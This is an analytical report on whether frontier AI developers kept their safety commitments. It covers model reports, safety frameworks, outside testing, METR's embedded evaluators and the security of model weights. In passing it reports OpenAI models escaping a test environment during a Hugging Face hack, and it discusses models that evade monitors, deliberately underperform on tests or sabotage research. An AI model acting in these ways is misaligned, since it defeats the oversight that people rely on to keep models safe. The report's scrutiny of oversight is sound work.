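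The evidence in the post doesn't fully support its title. A missing card doesn't prove that OpenAI ran no tests, and the body of the post limits the claim to the authors' "best knowledge". But OpenAI promised to publish reports, so the missing card matters even if the company did run tests. If Pro was the most capable model available, it was exactly the kind of model the White House text was meant to cover, and a card for a weaker model doesn't show how much more Pro can do. Unless OpenAI can show that the Thinking card covers Pro, this is the clearest breach in the table by a company that normally publishes on time. SB 53 was also in force by then, so whether Pro counted as a new or substantially modified model may matter legally.

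Google faced a similar complaint in February 2026 over an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, when the Midas Project, a watchdog, asked about these evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the older evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

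A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update. If so, users had it for seven days while Google pointed them to the report for the previous model. The timing makes that plausible, but Google had said otherwise. The promise, as Gallagher quotes it, commits Google to evaluating the update but doesn't mention publishing the results. If Google ran the extra tests, it may have kept that promise without giving the public a way to check.

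### The deadline for safety frameworks

Unlike the promises about model reports, the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework had a deadline, the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks, and Meta published one about a week before the summit. xAI had only its draft of placeholders, and Mistral and others published nothing.

Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the sixteen original signatories. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every component of the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several frameworks for addressing biological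 weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

Ten of the sixteen companies fell short, but only six are missing from METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, so some of the ten did publish something. Six is also the number of F grades, although the announcement doesn't name the companies that received them. If they are the same six, about four more companies published something that the Midas Project judged incomplete. That would make roughly six promises kept, four partly kept and six broken among the original signatories.

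Whether the middle group kept the promise depends on how strictly one reads it. Meta's framework commits the company to protecting its models from theft only as far as is "commercially practicable". In its framework from the same month, Google said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text contains neither condition. A company that publishes such a document has met the deadline, but it has also left itself a way to avoid doing what the document promises. The tracker's letter grades partly measure this sort of quality, so they aren't a measure of punctuality.

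### What the reports contain

A report published promptly can still omit most of the information called for in the White House text. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted the pages on each subject in the developers' reports on their flagship models.

| Report | Total pages | Pages on dangerous capabilities | Pages on outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 36 | 2 |
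| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (April version) | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | None listed |

Page counts are a crude measure, and two of these reports cover two models each, but the institute's notes on the contents show a similar pattern. Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations related to chemical and biological weapons, with human and AI results for comparison. OpenAI and Google gave numerical results for biological risks, cyberattacks and AI research. Meta wrote that experts had tested whether Llama 4 could help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks, but it gave no numbers and barely described the tests.

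Meta published its report promptly but included little information. Google's second card was late but fairly informative, so a scorecard based only on dates would wrongly favour Meta. In Meta's defence, the White House text covers results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". That exception might justify leaving out the details of a bioweapons test, but it is a poor reason for leaving out every numerical result when three competitors published theirs, so Meta's promise is best described as partly kept.

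The blogger TheZvi wrote in *GPT-5.6*, a review of OpenAI's June 2026 card, that OpenAI's cards still lack many things that Anthropic's include.

A developer can also shorten its future reports by changing what it tests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion (a model's ability to talk people into harmful acts or false beliefs) from the risks its Preparedness Framework requires it to assess before release. After that, a system card could omit persuasion and still follow the framework. OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", one of four risk categories in a second document that it wrote to comply with the new laws.

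### The missing risk tiers

That second document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's official framework under SB 53. It defines risk tiers from 1 to 3 for the other three categories, which are cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model in tier 2 for loss of control, for example, works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many ways of monitoring it.

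In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times by ignoring this document. It alleged that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for any of its major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the tiers don't appear in the system cards. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the law lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

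OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". Its system cards do contain ratings under the Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and says that none reaches that level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI raised the cybersecurity rating to "Critical", the highest level, for GPT-6 Astra.

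The framework's wording partly supports each side. In it, OpenAI commits to reviewing the tiers for each category before accepting a model's remaining risk, and to publishing "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" at launch. But OpenAI never expressly promises to publish the tier numbers. It estimates risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and describes the tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for self-improvement. The framework has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, so the charge that OpenAI failed to assign a tier there is weak.

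For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the missing tiers are mostly a matter of labelling, because the older ratings give readers roughly the same information. They give less information about loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for it, and the self-improvement rating covers only part of it. The cards don't show whether OpenAI thinks GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors reliably enough to reach the second or third tier. Unless OpenAI published that assessment elsewhere, it seems to have broken its promise to give details at launch, even if it never had to state a tier number. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra without a tier after the Hugging Face hack in July.

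The closest thing to an official response came on 16 November 2026, when California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. But the case centres on how OpenAI tested unreleased models, and the caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither a court nor the Attorney General appears to have ruled publicly on the missing tiers, so it is unknown whether they violated SB 53.

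## Do outside testers see models before release?

There is good evidence that outside groups tested several major OpenAI and Anthropic models before launch. The evidence for Google and Meta is weaker, and in one prominent case Google gave a model to the British government's testers only after the public had it. Outside testing leaves much less of a public record than a safety report does, because a developer can arrange or skip it without the public knowing.

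### The disputed promise at Bletchley

The promise that companies reportedly made at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 is the hardest to score because the published statement is weaker than the agreement Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, described. Neither the British government nor the companies have published a fuller text.

Accounts also differ on who agreed to what. One news report on Sunak's speech said eight companies had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI). It listed Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Computer Weekly mentioned only four developers.

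In April 2024 Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that neither had given the institute access. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also without letting the institute test them first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how such tests might work, but called them "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every country and said that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

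Some readers of the Politico report looked for the agreement and found no text in which the companies promised to submit future models to the British institute. Others disputed the report's facts. One commentator had heard privately, from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the article was very wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release. That account is anonymous and second-hand, and Clark's remarks suggest that Anthropic and the institute were still working out the basics. But Politico's sources were also anonymous, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about tests of models they haven't announced.

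The companies' silence is only weak evidence that they made a promise. If they had promised nothing, they could have said so when people accused them of breaking their word, but contradicting a prime minister in public would have been awkward while they were negotiating access with his officials. "Unknown" is the right label here for every company, because nobody can say what would have counted as keeping the promise.

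### What makes an outside test useful

A company could truthfully say that outsiders had tested its model if it gave one expert an afternoon with the finished product. A test's value depends on how long the testers have, whether they get a version without safeguards, can read the model's reasoning, and can publish what they find, and whether a bad result can delay the release.

METR, the research group that compared developers' safety frameworks, evaluated GPT-5 and shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August 2025, according to Sato, who works at METR. OpenAI launched the model six days later. That left OpenAI enough time to hear a warning, but not to retrain the model in response.

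Document reviews can take much longer. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, spent two months on a trial review of the sections on chemical and biological risk in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions. SecureBio broadly agreed with Anthropic's assessment. These details come from a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

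Safeguards affect testing because a released model normally refuses dangerous requests. If testers see only refusals, they can't tell whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or is declining to share it, and someone may later find a way round the refusals. Testers who can read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers can also look for signs that it has recognised the test or is deliberately doing badly.

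Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine internal models and their raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from developers' own use of AI. The companies had no right to approve the published report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some evaluations for approval, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

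OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 evaluation, which led METR to remove some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances and some context about the interim report. Sato says that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight. That is reassuring about this report, but a developer with the right to approve reports could also use that right to block an unfavorable one.

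Outside testers have the least influence over whether a model is released because, as Ee and O'Brien noted, the White House commitments don't tie that decision to test results.

Good access also doesn't guarantee a good test. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that testers need expertise suited to the system, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

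A test just before launch may come too late. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer has access to it. The OpenAI models responsible for the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 escaped from a test environment, which supports METR's argument.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest case of late government access is Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose safety report also came late. When TIME asked about outside testing in the summer of 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had shared the model with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google said UK AISI had received the model only after its release. The company had not answered a journalist's earlier question about government testing.

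If Sunak described the Bletchley agreement correctly and Google was party to it, Google's claim to be fulfilling its public commitments is false for this launch. But the published statement is too vague to show that Google broke the agreement. The White House commitments require outside red-teaming but don't require a government to do it, so Google could have kept that promise through the other three groups. Google's reply, as TIME reported it, doesn't establish whether those groups had the model before launch.

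Testing after release can still lead a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

### Testing by the US government

American arrangements are easier to follow because the government announced them. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that year it worked with its British counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and they published the results. Those tests show that two governments could get access early enough to do useful work, only months after Clark had called such testing very difficult.

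The agreements continued under the Trump administration. CAISI renegotiated the first two to reflect the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports, and on 5 May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. Developers may supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

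By then CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations. Calculating a compliance rate would also require a list of the models and the date CAISI got access to each. The total may include models from companies that made no promises to the US government. For example, CAISI has published an evaluation of a model from China's DeepSeek.

The announced terms also only "allow for" evaluations before release, in Axios' words, which is weaker than requiring a developer to submit every major model. If xAI released a model without a CAISI test, outsiders couldn't tell from the announcement whether it had broken its agreement. Meta was not among the five companies with announced agreements in May 2026, although Clegg had cited its relationship with the American institute as a reason for not dealing with every other country's institute.

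### How many launches had outside tests?

The table below covers seven launches for which there is some evidence with a date. Two entries are inferred from publication dates. If a developer publishes outside test results on launch day or the day after, the testers must have had the model earlier, unless the developer added the results to the report later.

| Model | Outside testing before launch? | Evidence |
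|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not by UK AISI; unclear for others | Google's statement to TIME |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None listed | The Future of Life Institute found no outside evaluations in Meta's report |
| o3 and o4-mini | Yes | Outside evaluations in a report published within a day of launch |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Outside evaluations in the launch-day report |
| GPT-5 | Yes | METR's interim report, six days before launch |
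| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | METR's summary of 26 June 2026, before general release in July |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | METR's summary of its "predeployment evaluation", 22 September 2026 |

The count of five in seven overstates how often outsiders test models before release, because the last three entries come from METR's own work, and evaluators publish the tests they ran, not the launches they weren't asked to test. The first four are a fairer sample because the Future of Life Institute chose them as the companies' flagship models in mid-2025, regardless of whether anyone had tested them. Outsiders clearly tested two of those four before launch, and possibly a third, Gemini. That puts the rate between 50% and 75%, though one more model could change it a lot.

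All five confirmed cases are models from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies with the broadest documented red-teaming in Wang and colleagues' scorecard.

The length of the testers' access is mostly unknown. METR must have had access to GPT-5 for more than six days, since it had already written an interim report by then. If system cards listed each tester's name, access dates and the version tested, anyone could calculate a proper rate.

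### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", and said Anthropic was committing to this immediately. The evaluators would check whether each developer followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

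Within about a month, Anthropic began keeping a promise that lets outsiders see things that might embarrass it or help its competitors. Six METR employees have company equipment and office space, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. Anthropic's reason for withholding the architecture details is that evaluators also work with other developers, and a leak would do a lot of damage, while the details rarely bear on risk. Staff can seek approval to share them when they do. The six employees are also kept separate from the rest of METR.

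METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as confidential intellectual property, and has the final say on what falls into those categories. In return, METR can state what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified, so readers might learn that something important is missing, but not what it is.

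Under the older terms, Anthropic could block a review completely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose that Anthropic had this veto over their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, but that it made no redactions and none of their conclusions changed during its review. Their assessment was fairly critical. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low in July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

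In May, METR (2026) had also published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate research. Anthropic clearly allowed some unwelcome findings to be published. But the public wouldn't see a review that Anthropic vetoed, so readers can't tell from the published reviews how often it used its veto.

Two weeks later, the redactions were much heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic let METR say so, and METR listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

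The public still learned something new from the assessment. Anthropic had written in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of that report that it had exceeded this factor, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public wording was defensible but more reassuring than the private wording. Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

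METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, contains another disagreement. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Neither November document is a good test of the October rules. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from them, not just information in a few agreed categories. METR's access for the assessment began on 12 August, two months before the announcement, so earlier terms probably applied. METR also worked from records and interviews, and did not request or get a chance to try the unreleased models.

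Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted the redactions made it harder for outsiders to verify METR's findings. He defended them by saying that the hidden details had commercial value and might help rival developers speed up. Not wanting to speed up rivals is a serious reason for secrecy if one fears a race, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

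Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a verdict alone is a poor substitute for the evidence, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An auditor can certify a company's accounts because accounting has standards, but AI safety researchers still need to see one another's evidence before they can develop standards. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

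*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) goes further and argues that METR is too small, too close to the company and too weak to act as a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. METR's critical reviews are evidence that these ties don't stop it from criticising the companies. Gyges's argument that METR lacks authority is stronger. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, whereas a bank can't ask its regulator to leave.

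Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet. METR is in a better position because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It is discussing with Anthropic how METR could pay for some of the embedded work.

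Other developers have promised or tried parts of this. OpenAI let one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its AI agents internally. METR reported in October 2026 that they found several new vulnerabilities. Their access was limited to that one safeguard. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, so that commitment is not yet due.

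## Do developers protect model weights as promised?

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether developers protect their model weights as promised. Public information includes policies, a few incidents and one well-documented change to a promise, but very little independent evidence about the defences themselves. Wang and colleagues gave scores of 17% and 23% for this promise, but those scores measure how much companies had published. A low score could mean that a company has poor security or that it keeps the details private.

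### What the promise covers

Companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property. The commitments require them to limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect staff who might steal or leak the weights, and store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

The text doesn't define "appropriately". It ties the insider programme to the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guards all its secrets badly could still comply. The promise also ends when a developer publishes the weights, because they are no longer secret.

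RAND, an American research organisation, provided a more exact measure of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
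|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme; interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
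| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set requirements for that level.

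RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over the details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### What developers say they have in place

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to maintaining or improving a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). GovAI points out that this commitment holds regardless of what competitors do. But in the policy, Anthropic describes the security part only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and doesn't claim to have reached any RAND level.

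The policy includes SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security roughly at that level once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. At that threshold, the company itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It acknowledges that it recommends more than it promises, and argues that it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It also recommends something like SL4 for models that can automate AI research. For those models, it promises ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logs, which AI systems would search for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

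Other developers' commitments are looser. Nearly all the published frameworks include measures for securing weights, but a listed measure may not be in place yet, and Meta and Google attached conditions to theirs in February 2025. Neither those frameworks nor OpenAI's short description of its access controls includes a claim to have reached a particular RAND level.

In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that no company had stated this publicly. If she was right, many of them were not yet reliably protected against their own employees. SL2, as RAND defines it, does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

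### The footnote Anthropic changed in May 2025

Under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed were criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, similar to those in RAND's SL3. A footnote limited the promise about employees.

In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 31 March 2025 (version 2.1), Anthropic promised robust controls "to mitigate most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which would mean someone like a skilled engineer working for a foreign intelligence service.

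On 14 May Anthropic rewrote the standard in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It now promised robust controls only against "basic insider risk", meaning risk from insiders who have no access to systems that process model weights. It classed anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, as a "sophisticated" insider, whom the standard does not cover. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

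"Sophisticated" is an odd word for this group, because the definition depends on access, not skill. The March promise covered an ordinary, disgruntled engineer with routine access to the weights, but the May promise did not.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote" and explained it in the policy's changelog. It wrote that, at this level, the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request) than from theft of the weights, and said few employees could steal them anyway. For models that automate research, it was mainly worried about the AI itself sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

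Garrison Lovely, a journalist, had just accused Anthropic of dropping an older promise to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When the security change came up in the comments on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely called it "a more significant walkback".

Anthropic may well be right that a jailbreak is the more likely route. But its point about the small number of employees is weak, since one person could give a very large number of people a model without safeguards by copying the weights and posting them online. RAND notes that controls on insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices, and Anthropic's promise still covered criminal hackers.

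The change narrowed the promise rather than merely clarifying it, because it excluded an identifiable group of people whom the standard had covered. This commitment therefore counts as "weakened", though Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the new wording and its reasons for the change.

Whether Anthropic also breached its policy depends on when it concluded that it could not rule out Opus 4 having reached the relevant threshold. The policy required ASL-3 security from that point, both for storing the model and for releasing it. If Anthropic reached that conclusion before 14 May, the old footnote was still in force. Anthropic would then have been in breach if its defences met only the new footnote and it had no temporary measures in place, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network.

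The timing looks suspicious but could also be innocent. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had started work on the standard in anticipation of models that might need it. People implementing a rule for the first time often find that it requires something they consider pointless. The changelog doesn't give the date of the conclusion about Opus 4 or the state of the defences that week, so whether there was a breach is "unknown".

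### Does an Amazon executive count as an insider?

Another dispute over the same footnote began in November 2025. Anthropic's customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights sit in those companies' data centres. Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this arrangement broke the promise on corporate espionage. He reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, a competent team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights without much difficulty.

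Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said Habryka's scenario was out of scope because people at a cloud company with this kind of access were insiders. He cited a US government definition that he thought supported this reading, and doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

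Habryka answered that he had asked five to fifteen people and none of them read "insider" that way. He understood the broad reading to exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, but Habryka was counting everyone who could reach the machines.

The text supports Habryka's reading more than Karnofsky's. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and elsewhere in the standard it promised to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the same criteria. In Karnofsky's favour, the footnote's definitions refer to access, not to who employs the person. But even if Habryka is right about the wording, that doesn't establish a breach. He inferred conditions in the data centres from ordinary industry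 practice, and Clinton, who presumably knew, couldn't say. Habryka did not think the choice especially reckless, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording. The 2026 policy no longer lists which attackers are in and out of scope. Anthropic found specific lists of controls for future models too rigid, so it now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about its security. This avoids disputes over footnotes but gives outsiders less to check.

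### Two incidents in October 2026

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the Justice Department's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that camera footage showed the engineer near the room on several dates, that the engineer was not authorised to enter it, and that security staff later found a similar device in a bag with the engineer's wallet.

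OpenAI reported the discovery to the FBI and fired the engineer, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. The company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

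*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the device was allegedly meant to capture conversations about OpenAI's technology. Recording conversations is a different problem from stealing weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that some technical ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, whereas the weights are an enormous file that somebody has to copy. The case is mixed evidence on the promise to detect insider threats. If the allegations are true, an employee managed to bug a room that was off limits, but the company found the device within days.

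In the same month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under twelve hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug-bounty rules, but Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

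Anthropic's own recommendations for preventing opportunistic theft of weights include centralised controls on third-party applications, so the way in was embarrassing. But a company can have a poorly secured payroll system and well-guarded weights, since sensible security teams spend most on protecting what matters most. The intrusion shows that Cathedral got past one set of defences, but not how many more stood between the systems it reached and the weights.

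### Why neither a theft nor a quiet year settles it

Even a theft of weights might not break the promise, because developers promised only to take precautions, which can fail. RAND defines its security levels by what a system can "likely" thwart, and Anthropic promised protection against "most" attackers. A company that had promised only to stop criminals would have kept its word even if a foreign intelligence service stole its weights.

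RAND lists at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing news reports about Meta in March 2023 and Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak breached the White House commitments, because Meta signed them four months after its leak and Mistral never signed them.

A year without a reported theft is even weaker evidence that a developer protects its weights as promised. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by top states. A careless company may also have avoided theft by luck.

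### Proof without a map for burglars

To judge whether developers keep this promise, outsiders would need to know who can access the weights, through which systems, and how well the defences held up against skilled attackers. That information would also help a thief, so Clinton's refusal to discuss partnerships was reasonable, even though it left Habryka's question unanswered.

A developer could reassure the public without helping a thief much by publishing the RAND security level it aims for, the rough number of people with access, and the name of its last outside auditor, with the date and scope of the audit. Anthropic's 2025 standard called for plans for independent checks of its risk assessments, sample audits of its controls and tests by expert attackers, but the findings were to go to management. Under its 2026 policy, a third party will review Anthropic's compliance about once a year,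 with a focus on whether it followed its procedures, so the company could pass even if its defences would not stop a crime syndicate.

It would be more useful for an independent auditor to test the defences and publish a short verdict. Attackers could use a bad verdict to choose which company to try first, so the auditor should give the company time to fix the problems before publishing it. A shared standard would also stop companies from choosing an easy test. Certification looks feasible up to about SL3, where RAND's experts broadly agreed on what a developer should do. A certificate for SL4 or SL5 would mean less, because the experts disagree about whether the measures would work.

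Confidential reports to government could cover what an audit misses, such as thefts and near misses. An agency could see the details and publish only yearly totals, giving the public at least a count of reported incidents. Holding descriptions of every developer's defences would make the agency a target, so it might be better for inspectors to read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices. California's existing incident-reporting duty is probably too narrow to cover a quiet theft.

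The nuclear, chemical and health care sectors already have systems of this kind. A RAND study of their security rules identifies four things such a system needs: capable institutions, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. California's SB 53 provides a little enforcement, since the state can fine a company that breaks its promise to protect model weights. But audits aren't mandatory, so the state has no routine way to find out that a company has broken that promise.

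## Do developers act on outsiders' reports of flaws and share what they learn?

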